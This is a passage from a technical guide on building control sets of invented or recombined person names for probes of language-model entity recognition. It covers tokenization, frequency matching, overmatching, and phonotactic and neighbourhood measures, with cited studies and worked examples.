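The strength of these associations depended on the training text. With no context, GPT-2 XL produced the right surname for 50.7% of a set of people prominent in the news, while the original GPT, trained on fiction, did so for none of them. Newer models make similar associations when asked. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, prompted a language model to recall up to four famous people with the same or a similar name, including people who shared only the given name or surname, and then took a vote among their nationalities. This identified the nationality of a name's owner with 0.817 accuracy across 99 countries. The prompt requests famous people, and the model guesses the nationality directly when it recalls nobody, so the result doesn't show that these associations arise whenever a model reads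 a name.

For a probe that reads the last token, the surname may matter more than the given name. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for single neurons that respond strongly and consistently at the last token of an entity's name. They found one neuron for both Helen of Troy and Troy, and another for both Atlético de Madrid and Madrid. The last word of a name seems able to activate another entity's representation, so "Jodie Trump" may be a worse control name than "Donald Foster".

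A researcher can screen for strong associations by giving the tested model each part of a name alone and looking at its predictions, as Shwartz and colleagues did for given names. If "Donald" fails the screen, the researcher should also remove Donald Trump from the celebrity list. Otherwise, "Donald" would occur only in the known class, and the probe could use it as a cue.

### Changing a celebrity's name slightly

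A lightly altered celebrity name keeps most of the original's length and spelling. The usual measure of how far two strings differ is the Levenshtein edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Let $D_{i,j}$ be the distance between the first $i$ letters of string $a$ and the first $j$ letters of string $b$. Then $D_{i,0}=i$, $D_{0,j}=j$, and

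$$D_{i,j} = \min\big(D_{i-1,j}+1,\; D_{i,j-1}+1,\; D_{i-1,j-1}+[a_i \neq b_j]\big),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two letters differ and 0 if they match. George and Georg are one deletion apart, and Clooney and Clowney one substitution. The same distance can represent a large change or a small one. Changing Elba to Elga replaces a quarter of the letters, while changing Whitehouse to Whithouse removes only a tenth.

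*NAMESAKES* is the fullest published example of this method. It pairs each of its 1,269 public figures with an altered name and tests image generators on both. The researchers split about 190,000 names from Wikipedia into parts and pooled the parts. They replaced each part of a public figure's name with the nearest different part from the pool that began with the same letter, breaking ties at random. None of the new full names matched any of the original 190,000.

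Because the replacements come from real page titles, most of them are genuine names. Yet the pairs show how much can change along with a letter or two:

| Real name | Altered name | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| George Clooney | Georg Clowney | A German-looking given name; "clown" in the surname |
| Katie Holmes | Kathie Holes | A surname that is an ordinary English word |
| Whitney Blake | Whitley Blaže | A letter that English names lack |
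| Shah Rukh Khan | Shaha Rush Kōan | An English word in the middle; a letter with a macron |
| Ali Zafar | Adi Zafer | Little obvious change |

An initial also caused an error, turning a name that began with "J." into "Jr. Poul Gatty". An image model may ignore such details, but a probe on a language model's activations could use all of them, much as stray characters in LAION-MI revealed which set a caption came from.

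To test whether image models treat the altered names as unknown, the researchers generated four pictures for each name and computed two measures from the faces. Dispersion measures how much the four faces differ, and should be low if the model has memorised a face. Centroid similarity measures how closely the average face for a name matches the nearest average face for any other name. It should be high for unknown people, because the model gives them generic faces.

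On one model, SDXL-Base, the researchers compared the altered names with 100 random recombinations of given names and surnames from the same pool. The altered names had higher dispersion (0.58 against 0.55, $p=0.008$), which fits the idea that the model had memorised no face for them. They also had lower centroid similarity (0.54 against 0.56, $p=0.046$), meaning that their average faces were more distinctive. The researchers count this as further support, but by their own reasoning a more distinctive average face is a sign of memorisation. The difference may mean little, because it is small and an average of four faces is noisier when the faces vary more. Either way, the two kinds of invented name produced measurably different results in the same model, so a researcher can't assume they are interchangeable.

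A classifier that used both measures then tried to separate the real names from the altered ones. The AUCs depended heavily on fame:

| Image model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.859 | 0.947 | 0.760 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.772 | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.781 | 0.888 | 0.639 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.785 | 0.844 | 0.681 |

For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. If the classifier had been detecting odd spelling, it should have separated obscure people from their altered names as easily as it separated famous people from theirs. This is a good check that recognition probes could also use. But it covers only what two measurements of faces can reveal, and a probe with thousands of weights might still separate the obscure names from their altered versions by spelling.

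The altered names also seem to have differed from real ones in other ways. On the two SDXL models, the face-detection software found no face in 5.6% to 6.6% of the pictures for altered names, compared with less than 1.8% for real names, which suggests that the models did not always treat the odd names as names of people. The AUC on SDXL-Base also varied from 0.77 for people labelled Asian to 0.96 for people labelled Black. One possible reason, according to the researchers, is that they did not control the apparent origin of the altered names.

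A near-miss name may also evoke the original person. This seems to have been uncommon in the image models, at least for the more famous half of the celebrities. SDXL-Base probably would not have reached 0.947 on that half if names like "Georg Clowney" had regularly produced the celebrity's face.

Language models may be better at recognising a person from a misspelled name. Nishida and colleagues compared the answers of 13 models under different versions of a name. Small differences in accents, punctuation or accepted spelling changed the fewest outcomes, and aliases and abbreviations changed the most. Common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo, were in between. Sometimes a single letter changed the answer. Pythia 12B correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player but identified "Stan Covaleski" as an actor. These errors come from Wikipedia's redirect pages,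 so people do make them, and some were probably in the models' training data. A new alteration may be harder for a model to connect to the celebrity.

Yona and colleagues found internal evidence of the same effect. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing that neuron's activity cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of its normal level and left its recall of facts about Donald Trump almost unchanged, so the neuron plays a part in recall. The results were much less consistent in other model families. For some variants, the surname alone may select the neuron.

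If a language model treats a near-miss such as "Georg Clowney" as a misspelling of "George Clooney", it has recognised someone, and the "unknown" label is wrong. Near-misses therefore work better as a separate test than as the main control set. A high probe score for "Georg Clowney" could reflect recognition of the actor or just a familiar-looking string. The model's answers to questions about Clowney would help to show which.

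### Building new surnames

The usual method is to pair a real given name with an invented surname that nobody has, which avoids famous bearers and most collisions.

A letter model learns from a list of real surnames which letters tend to follow which. In a version that looks back two letters, the probability of a surname with letters $c_1, \dots, c_n$ is

$$P(c_1 \dots c_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n+1} P(c_i \mid c_{i-2}\,c_{i-1}),$$

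with special markers for the start of the name and for its end, $c_{n+1}$. Suppose the list consists of Barton, Barlow, Carter, Harlow, Marlow and Marsden. One of the six begins with C, and every one continues with "ar". After "ar", the next letter is l in three names, t in two and s in one. After "arl", the rest is always "ow". The model therefore generates "Carlow" with probability $\tfrac16 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac1{12}$. It generates "Harsden" with probability $\tfrac16 \times \tfrac16 = \tfrac1{36}$.

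This small model returns one of its six source surnames in five of every nine draws on average, so the researcher has to delete the copies. A larger source list allows more new names. Looking back three or four letters makes the spelling more natural but produces more copies, while looking back only one letter does the reverse. The researcher can also use the same probabilities as a phonotactic score to choose the most natural names.

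The syllable method cuts surnames into beginnings, middles and endings and joins them in new combinations. Twenty beginnings, 10 middles and 15 endings give 3,000 possible surnames, such as "Wexerley" from Wex-, -er- and -ley. The researcher can easily control the length or origin of the names by choosing suitable pieces. But the pieces recur, so a probe could learn to detect endings that celebrities' surnames lack. In a set of 100 names, each of the 15 endings would occur about seven times.

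A built surname can also be the name of something else, as "Carlow" is of a town in Ireland. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested models on human names that resemble other things. The models were more likely to label place-like names as places and organisation-like names as organisations, and they very often failed to detect names that resembled minerals, bacteria or syndromes. If the model doesn't recognise a built surname as a person's name, the probe may separate people from things. A dictionary and a gazetteer will catch most of these cases, and the researcher can also ask the tested model what kind of thing each name refers to.

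The main objection to built surnames is that a probe can use their novelty as a cue. A celebrity's surname appears many times in the training text, while "Harsden" may appear rarely or never, and its tokens may form an unfamiliar sequence. Most real people whom a model doesn't recognise have surnames that appear often in that text, so a probe that separates celebrities' names from built ones may fail on these people's names.

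### Asking a language model

A researcher can also ask a chatbot for a hundred fictional names, specifying gender, origin and length. Each name usually looks natural, but the set tends to be repetitive, as the Claude models' frequent use of "Elena Vasquez" suggested.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured this repetition in 44,782 short stories by 20 models, written in English, Spanish, French and German. The stories contained 88,919 characters, of whom 57,878 had proper names. When the models chose names freely, the most frequent name accounted for 20.9% of a model's named characters on average, and the top five for 45.5%. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most common names in all four languages, while Gemma 3 27B favoured Tiber.

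Their main measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random have the same name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)} .$$

The average was 7.3%. The formula is just as useful for checking a control set. If 20 of 100 invented people are called Elara and the other given names are all different, the formula gives $380/9900$, or 3.8%.

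Forbidding a model's favourite names only partly solves the problem. When the researchers gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names to avoid, the top name's share fell to 7.9%, but new favourites appeared. In about 200 stories each, Gemma used Hemlock 44 times and Llama 3.3 70B used Zorvath 78 times. The names also became more unusual. In English, the share of characters whose given name appears in the US birth records fell from 52.2% to 20.2%, so a control set built this way would replace one cue, overused names, with another, unusual names. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference.

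Asking for several options worked much better. The model wrote its story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each. A program chose one set at random according to those probabilities. This reduced repetition by 89%. Adding a running count of names and a rule against frequent ones increased the reduction to 95%, and 43.7% of English given names were still in the birth records. However, the count treated "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted only the first part of each name, the chance of a repeat was 1.0% instead of 0.4%. Researchers who use this method should count given names and surnames separately.

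These figures come from stories written one at a time, and most of the freely named characters had only a given name. A model that writes a hundred full names in one answer can take account of the names already in the list, so it may repeat fewer of them.

A favourite name may also be familiar to the tested model. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, generated 20,000 stories with four models and found Elias in 26.5% of them, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. They also searched the open training data of one of the four, OLMo 3. Elara occurred 108 times per million words in the stories used for post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), about once per million in web fiction, and practically never in a collection of 2,700 published novels. A name can therefore be very rare in human writing and still appear repeatedly in a model's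 training data, attached to different fictional people. Such a name is a poor choice for an unfamiliar name, particularly if the tested model generated it.

### Comparing the methods

Recombination is the best starting point for most control sets. Its worst problem is collisions, which a researcher can find and remove, while odd spelling is hard to repair once it runs through a whole list. Built surnames are useful when every common combination belongs to a real person. A language model is more useful for reviewing a list than for writing one. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

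| Method | Naturalness | Collision risk | Control over surface cues | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombining real names | High if both parts share an origin | High | Strong, and exact for single parts if they come from the celebrities themselves | High |
| Altering a celebrity's name | Uneven | Low for full names, but the name may evoke the original celebrity | Good for length and first letter, poor for accents and apparent origin | Limited by the celebrity list |
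| Building new surnames | Moderate | Low once copies are removed | Good for length and letter patterns, poor for familiarity | High with a letter model, lower with a few syllables |
| Asking a language model | High at first, lower when favourites are forbidden | High for ordinary-sounding names | Weak, because the model may not follow the instructions | Low unless the researcher counts and rejects repeats |

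## Matching the number and familiarity of tokens

Two names with nearly the same spelling can be tokenized differently. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that keeps "Emily" whole but splits "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". Matching names by number of letters would miss this difference.

### How a tokenizer splits a name

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) describes. The algorithm starts with single characters as its only tokens. It then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this a fixed number of times.

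Suppose the sample contains Jordan 90 times, Morgan 60 times and Harlan 5 times. The tokenizer first merges the most common pair, a+n (155 times), then o+r (150). The next three merges join the rest of Jordan, whose remaining pairs each occur 90 times. After five merges, Jordan is a single token, Morgan takes four (M, or, g, an) and Harlan takes five (H, a, r, l, an). Real vocabularies are much larger (32,000 tokens for Llama 2 and 128,000 for Llama 3), but frequent strings still become whole tokens first.

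Few first names are common enough to be a single token. Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida voter records, through the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 23,095 were a single token in at least one model, and 4,052 in all 12. Among the more common names, a one-standard-deviation increase in log frequency multiplied the odds of being a single token by 2.94, while a one-standard-deviation increase in length roughly halved them. Gender and ethnic origin still made a difference after adjusting for frequency and length, so matching names by token count can't replace matching them by demographics.

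Before BPE starts, a pre-tokenizer splits the text into word-like units, and no token can span two units. According to *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025), GPT-2's pre-tokenizer leaves a single space attached to the front of the following word. With this kind of pre-tokenizer, a given name and surname together always take at least two tokens, however famous the person is, and the full name's token count is the sum of the counts for its parts.

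*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu et al., 2026) gives token counts for names in Qwen3-8B. Michael Jordan, Taylor Swift, Emily Dickinson and Vera Rubin take two tokens each. Rubin, an astronomer, is much less famous than Swift, but both parts of her name are common. Einstein, Messi and Beyoncé take one token each. An invented full name can't be a single token, which is another reason to leave single names out of the celebrity list.

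### Spaces, capitals and accents

A word can have a different token count at the start of a line than in the middle of a sentence, because only the mid-sentence form has a space before it. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) found 5,178 words that OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer stores whole in one form and splits in the other. For example, "together" can be one token after a space but two tokens, "to" and "gether", without it.

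Whether a first name is a single token can depend on its capitalisation and whether a space precedes it. Nayeem and Rafiei tried eight combinations of capitals and leading spaces, and found 9,131 first names that were a single token in at least one form under the Llama 3.1 tokenizer. Only 5,148 were a single token with a capital initial and a leading space, the usual form inside a sentence. For the GPT-5 tokenizer, the numbers were 13,575 and 6,769.

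A name can take more tokens in lower case than when capitalised. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Writing a word entirely in capitals can also increase the count. In examples from *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), "Running" is one token under Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, but "RUNNING" is two under Llama 3, one under Gemma 2 and three under Mistral.

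Accents often increase the token count too, though the amount varies. In an example from *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a BPE tokenizer split accented words such as "Cómo" into smaller pieces more often than a unigram tokenizer, which chooses its vocabulary using a statistical model of the text. "Beyoncé" is an exception, presumably because the singer's fame made the accented spelling common.

It is therefore best to count tokens in the exact prompt the model will receive, with the same punctuation and spacing around every name. Brzezinka located each name's last token in the same encoded prompt the model received, which avoids reading activations one position too early or late.

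### One list, two tokenizers

Brzezinka's lists of athletes show that a match in token count can depend on the tokenizer. Under the smaller models' tokenizer, the obscure athletes' names averaged 3.98 tokens and the fabricated names averaged 3.90. Under the larger models' tokenizer, they averaged 6.02 and 6.76. The following AUCs come from token count alone.

| Comparison | Smaller models' tokenizer | Larger models' tokenizer |
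|---|---|---|
| Obscure and fabricated athletes | 0.515 | 0.638 |
| Famous and obscure athletes | 0.694 | 0.518 |
| Famous and fabricated athletes | 0.681 | 0.612 |
| Famous and fabricated writers | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Famous and fabricated musicians | 0.509 | 0.505 |

The obscure and fabricated athletes were well matched in number of tokens for the smaller models but clearly mismatched for the larger ones. Brzezinka's probes separated the two groups in the smaller models too, so the number of tokens can't be the only difference they detected. The lists of writers and musicians show that names can be matched under both tokenizers.

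A researcher who tests several models can build a separate list for each tokenizer or keep only names that match under all of them. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) takes the first approach in an experiment that swaps Alice and Bob for Clara and David. It requires exactly equal token counts, which left 30 valid sets of sentences for Pythia 2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B. The second approach makes the models easier to compare but shrinks the list. There may be fewer tokenizers to check than models, since GPT-4, OLMo 3 and Phi-4 all gave the same splits in Nayeem and Rafiei's test.

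### Evidence that token counts matter inside models

Research on bias gave early evidence that the number of tokens in a name can affect a model. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) sorted 686 first names by race or ethnicity, gender and the number of tokens each name has in BERT, an older language model. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name shouldn't affect the answer. For each name, they recorded how often wrong answers containing a particular word misled the model. For example, when the question used "Nichelle", 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" misled the model.

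Each name had a profile of error rates, and a simple rule assigned it to whichever of two groups had the closer average profile. The rule would have been right about half the time if the model had treated the groups alike, but for most pairs of groups it was right almost every time. This was true of groups that differed only in token count, such as Black women's names with one and with three tokens, and of most groups with the same token count but a different race or gender. But the rule could not separate one-token Asian men's names from one-token Asian women's names.

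The effects were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2, whose tokenizer splits "Nancy" into "N" and "ancy", while BERT's keeps it whole. Names with more tokens are usually rarer, so frequency may explain part of the apparent effect of token count.

Nayeem and Rafiei tried to reduce that problem in newer models. They paired 200 one-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching each pair on frequency in the voter records, length in letters, gender and ethnic origin. Each model read a description of an applicant and had to continue a sentence describing the named person in one adjective. At a middle layer, they measured how strongly the activations favoured words such as "excellent" over words such as "lacking". In 100 pairs they had not used to set up the measure, one-token names scored 0.366 higher in Qwen3-4B and 0.026 higher in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference in Ministral 3B was 0.001, with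 a confidence interval that included zero.

The researchers could not see how often each name occurred in the training data, so they don't claim that splitting a name caused the difference. The cause matters less for a control set. Activations can differ even between names that don't refer to anyone in particular, and a probe could use that difference if celebrity names have fewer tokens than invented ones.

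### A matching procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put every celebrity and candidate name into the same prompt and count the tokens in the given name and the surname separately.
2. Consider only candidates with the same pair of counts as the celebrity.
3. Among these, prefer names whose tokens are about as frequent as the celebrity's.
4. Give most weight to the last token, or reuse the same one, because the probe usually reads the activations there.

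First names and surnames need separate token counts because a one-token first name with a three-token surname has the same total as a three-token first name with a one-token surname, but the surname starts at a different position. For this reason, *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) requires paired phrases to have word boundaries at the same token positions, and notes that equal total length is not enough.

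Recombining celebrities' names, as described earlier, completes all four steps at once. Under the Qwen3-8B tokenizer, Michael Jordan, Taylor Swift, Emily Dickinson and Vera Rubin each take one token for the given name and one for the surname. Exchanging the surnames gives Michael Swift, Taylor Rubin, Emily Jordan and Vera Dickinson. Every part is still a single token, so we know the new counts without rerunning the tokenizer. Both lists contain the same eight tokens and the same four last tokens. Real people may well have the new names, so the names still need screening.

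Names that share a surname should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a probe may learn that "Jordan" means a celebrity and then misclassify Emily Jordan solely because of the surname. If a surname evokes one famous person, as Obama does, it is better to use a different last token of similar frequency.

When recombination isn't possible, we can score the candidates. Let $f_{\text{last}}$ be the frequency of a name's last token per million tokens of text, and $f_{\min}$ that of its rarest token. For a celebrity $a$ and a candidate $b$ with the same pair of counts, a simple distance is

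$$d(a,b) = \left|\log_{10}\frac{f_{\text{last}}(a)}{f_{\text{last}}(b)}\right| + \frac12\left|\log_{10}\frac{f_{\min}(a)}{f_{\min}(b)}\right| .$$

The weight of one half is a judgement. Nayeem and Rafiei built their pairs using a similar weighted sum of differences. The splits and frequencies in the following example are illustrative and have not been checked in a tokenizer.

| Name | Tokens | Counts | $f_{\text{last}}$ | $f_{\min}$ | Distance from Idris Elba |
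|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idris Elba | Id, ris, El, ba | 2 + 2 | 40 | 8 | |
| Cedric Tamba | Ced, ric, Tam, ba | 2 + 2 | 40 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Selwyn Calvo | Sel, wyn, Cal, vo | 2 + 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| Paul Kowalczyk | Paul, K, owal, czyk | 1 + 3 | | | Rejected |

"Paul Kowalczyk" has the right total number of tokens but the wrong split between first name and surname. "Selwyn Calvo" has the right split, but its last token is four times rarer than Elba's, and its rarest token is ten times rarer than Elba's rarest. "Cedric Tamba" is the best choice if it also passes the checks on sound, spelling and origin.

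Token frequencies should come from the model's training data if that data is public. If not, a large sample of web text run through the same tokenizer gives a reasonable ranking. Exact figures aren't essential. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026), a study of Amharic and Hausa, uses a control that shuffles word roots only among words in the same tenth of the frequency range. The same rule works for choosing replacement names.

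A simpler option is to keep only names with one pair of token counts. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) does something similar for ordinary words, repeating its experiments with only two-token words and finding the same patterns. For names, however, keeping only one-token parts would remove many celebrities with less common names and make the list less varied in origin.

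### Familiar strings and known people

Two lists can match on every measure of single tokens and still differ in whether the tokens form a real word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether that difference shows up in activations. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words while keeping each token in its usual position. The "ing" of "directing", for example, could only end a nonword. Both lists were therefore built from the same tokens.

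For each layer of Llama 2 7B, they classified held-out strings by finding the four training examples with the most similar activations at the last token. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 of 32, and fell slightly after layer 20. The same test at the second-to-last token reached only 61%, which suggests that the signal depends on the completed word and not just on which tokens commonly occur together.

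Kaplan and colleagues' classifier succeeded on words like "directing", which have no biography attached, because the model responds differently to strings it has learned as units. A recognition probe could use the same difference. If the invented surnames are new strings, such as "Harsden", a probe may separate them from "Jordan" even when their tokens match perfectly and the model knows nothing about either person. Kaplan and colleagues tested words, not names, so the size of the effect for surnames is uncertain, but the risk is still a strong reason to prefer real surnames to invented ones.

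Choosing invented names that look natural to people does little to stop a probe from separating them from real names by token familiarity. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced their shuffled strings with entries from a database of nonwords designed to look plausible to people, the classifier became more accurate. Its mistakes suggest that it detects familiarity rather than whether a word is real. It rejected the real but uncommon word "Unitarianism" and accepted "nonwith", which is made of familiar parts.

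Feucht and colleagues found a related change at the last token of known entities. They trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single activation vector in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. When the model had answered correctly about an entity, the probes lost much of their accuracy at its last token within the first few layers. The same drop occurred at the last token of multi-token words, but not at earlier tokens in the entity names. The researchers call this effect token erasure and suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or entity.

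The erasure experiments covered only known entities and left open what happens with fictional towns or people who aren't famous. If erasure is weaker for invented names, the last token would be easier to read from those names than from celebrities' names. A probe could then pick out invented names by a repeated ending such as "-ley", even in the middle layers. Matching the last token guards against this. The erasure effect can't serve as a familiarity test for individual names, because a score based on it recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words and entities in a sample of Wikipedia articles.

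Token count seems to matter less than familiarity once the model has combined the tokens. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, gave a model only the activation vector from an entity's last token and tried to make it write out the full name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. Phi-2, one of those models, reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences. How often a name occurred in the Pile, a large public training set, affected success more than its number of tokens, although frequency and token count are correlated.

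Token matching doesn't control for how familiar the full name is. "Emily Jordan" has familiar parts, but "Michael Jordan" is also familiar as a whole. A high score for the celebrity could mean that the model has stored facts about him, or only that the two words often appeared together in its training data. Matching names on how often their words appear together would remove that difference, but it would usually remove the signal as well.

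### Overmatching

Overmatching means matching on a property that is itself a result of the model's knowledge. The most tempting example is the probability of the surname given the first name. If the surname has tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, this is

$$P(\text{surname} \mid \text{given name}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{given name}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) .$$

The model gives many celebrities' surnames a high probability after their first names because it has learned about these people. Few invented names have equally high probabilities, so a researcher who mistakes a large gap between the lists for another surface cue will have trouble matching them. Shwartz and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8% after "Donald", which left at most 29.2% for any other surname.

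An illustrative calculation shows the damage. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the celebrities and 2% of a large pool of candidate names. The surname probability is high for 95% of the names it recognises and 5% of those it doesn't. Without matching on this probability, a probe that read recognition perfectly would have an AUC of

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(0.90 - 0.02) = 0.94 .$$

The surname probability is high for 86% of the celebrities but only 6.8% of the candidates. If the researcher selects candidates so that 86% of them also have a high value, the model will recognise about 24% of the selected names instead of 2%. The perfect probe's AUC will fall to 0.83 because the matching has put known names in the unknown class. If the researcher instead drops celebrities until only 6.8% of them have a high value, the model will recognise about 37% of the remaining celebrities, and the AUC will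 fall to 0.67.

The same problem affects the later tokens of a rare surname. Feucht and colleagues note that a model may recognise the Eiffel Tower from "The", "E" and "iff" alone. A model trained on a lot of text about Giannis Antetokounmpo may recognise him before the end of his surname, which would make the remaining tokens easy to predict. For a common surname such as Dickinson, the later tokens may be predictable because many people have that surname.

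The number of times the full name occurs in the training data is slightly different, because it is a cause of the model's knowledge rather than a result. But if an invented name occurred as often as "Michael Jordan", the model would probably have learned about someone with that name, so matching on this number would also remove the signal.

A useful test for whether to match a property is whether a stranger's name could easily have the same value as a celebrity's. For example, a stranger can have a two-token name made of very common tokens, but is unlikely to have a surname that the model confidently predicts from the first name.

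| Token statistic | Match or report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the given name and in the surname | Match exactly | The tokenizer fixes them without using the model's knowledge |
| Last token | Match its identity or, if the surname evokes one person, its frequency | The probe usually reads the activations there |
| Frequency of the rarest token | Match approximately | Rare tokens can produce unusual activations |
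| Length of the last token's input vector | Report | It can reveal a poor frequency match, but training on text about a celebrity may also affect it |
| Predictability of later tokens within the surname | Report | It mixes familiarity with the surname and recognition of the person |
| Probability of the surname given the first name | Report only | It is high for many celebrities because the model knows them |
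| Probability of the full name | Report only | It includes the surname probability |
| Occurrences of the full name in the training data | Report only | They largely determine what the model can learn about the person |

The reported statistics are still useful for finding errors. A large gap in the length of the input vector, the cue Galeone and colleagues found, is a reason to recheck the last tokens. A large gap in surname probability is normal. If that gap is small, either the model doesn't know the celebrities well or some invented names are familiar to it. An invented name with an unusually high surname probability should be among the first to check for a real bearer.

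## Matching sound and spelling patterns

An invented surname can match a celebrity's in token count and still look odd. "Mortin" and "Mtorin" contain the same six letters and might well take the same number of tokens, but only "Mortin" looks like an English surname. Two measures from psycholinguistics, phonotactic probability and neighbourhood density, quantify this difference. If the invented names reuse the celebrities' surnames, both lists already match on these measures. Researchers need the measures when they take surnames from another source, and especially when they invent new ones.

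### Phonotactic probability

Phonotactics are the rules and probabilities that govern which sounds follow which in a language. English speakers tend to accept "blick" as a possible word, reject "bnzk" and place "bnick" somewhere in between, so a useful measure has to be graded. The usual one is the probability of each sound, or each letter, given the one before it. For a name with letters $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a start marker $x_0$ and an end marker $x_{n+1}$, the score is

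$$S = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \log_{10} P(x_i \mid x_{i-1}).$$

Each probability comes from counts in a list of real names. For example, $P(t \mid r)$ is the number of times "rt" occurs divided by the number of times "r" occurs. Averaging stops longer names from scoring lower just because they have more steps.

Suppose the list is Barton, Burton, Morton, Martin, Marlow and Harlow. A pair of letters that never occurs would have a probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so the example uses 0.01 instead.

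| Step | Mortin | Probability | Mtorin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start → m | 3/6 | start → m | 3/6 |
| 2 | m → o | 1/3 | m → t | 0.01 |
| 3 | o → r | 1/6 | t → o | 3/4 |
| 4 | r → t | 4/6 | o → r | 1/6 |
| 5 | t → i | 1/4 | r → i | 0.01 |
| 6 | i → n | 1 | i → n | 1 |
| 7 | n → end | 1 | n → end | 1 |
| Score | | −0.33 | | −0.74 |

A typical step has a probability of about 0.46 in "Mortin" and 0.18 in "Mtorin". With a full list of surnames, the usual way to avoid zeros is to add one to every count.

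*The UCI Phonotactic Calculator* (Mayer, Kondur and Sundara, 2025) tested several versions of this measure against eight sets of human ratings of made-up words in English, Polish, Spanish and Turkish. For each set, the best version used only the preceding sound and the edges of the word, as the formula above does, rather than a sound's fixed position in the word. Weighting the counts by word frequency usually didn't help. It therefore makes sense to count each surname once, so that Smith and Jones don't dominate.

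A name's average score can hide one very low-scoring step. *Stochastic phonological grammars and acceptability* (Coleman and Pierrehumbert, 1997) analysed six people's judgements of spoken nonsense words. An impossible sequence usually lowered a word's rating, but familiar parts, such as the "-ation" in "mrupation", could make up for it. They may not do so in a probe, because an odd opening like "Mt" may produce a rare token. Each name's lowest step is therefore worth recording as well as its average.

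Scoring can favour celebrities' surnames because, unlike invented ones, they are probably on the list that supplies the counts. In the example, Harlow scores −0.25, but removing it from the list first lowers its score to −0.77, slightly below that of "Mtorin". The effect is much smaller with thousands of surnames, but it can still matter for unusual ones such as Schwarzenegger. Leaving each surname out of the counts when scoring it fixes the problem.

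### Neighbourhood density

An invented name's neighbourhood density is the number of real names at an edit distance of one from it. "Mortin" has two neighbours on the six-name list, Morton and Martin. "Mtorin" has none, because the closest names are three edits away.

Many real words have no neighbours either. *Jiwar* (Alzahrani, 2025), a database and calculator for such measures, cites figures of 43.9% for two-syllable English words and 2.5% for one-syllable words. Since many surnames are long, a plain neighbour count would often be zero for both lists and hide real differences. OLD20 avoids this by averaging the edit distances to the 20 nearest words. In the small example, the average distance to the two nearest names is 1 for "Mortin" and 3 for "Mtorin".

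Words with many neighbours usually consist of common sound sequences (*Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs*, 2020). But a long surname can be made entirely of common sequences and have no neighbours, so matching names on one measure doesn't guarantee a match on the other. Most ready-made tools, such as the five-language database described in *CLEARPOND* (Marian, Bartolotti and colleagues, 2012), count neighbours among ordinary words, so researchers have to supply their own list of surnames. It also helps to check whose surnames the neighbours are, because the model may recognise a celebrity's surname even with one letter changed.

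### How Wuggy builds a matched pseudoword

Psycholinguists have long faced a similar problem. In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and decide whether it is a word. If the made-up words look odd, people can answer correctly without recognising the real ones. Keuleers and Brysbaert (2010), in *Wuggy*, introduced a program that builds a matching pseudoword for each real word. It works as follows:

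1. The program splits the real word into syllables, and each syllable into an opening consonant or cluster, a vowel and a closing consonant or cluster. Barton becomes b-a-r and t-o-n.
2. From a dictionary already split in this way, it counts how often each piece follows another.
3. It keeps only combinations with the same structure as the real word, such as two syllables with pieces of the same length.
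4. It searches first for candidates whose transition frequencies are very close to those of the real word, then gradually widens the search.
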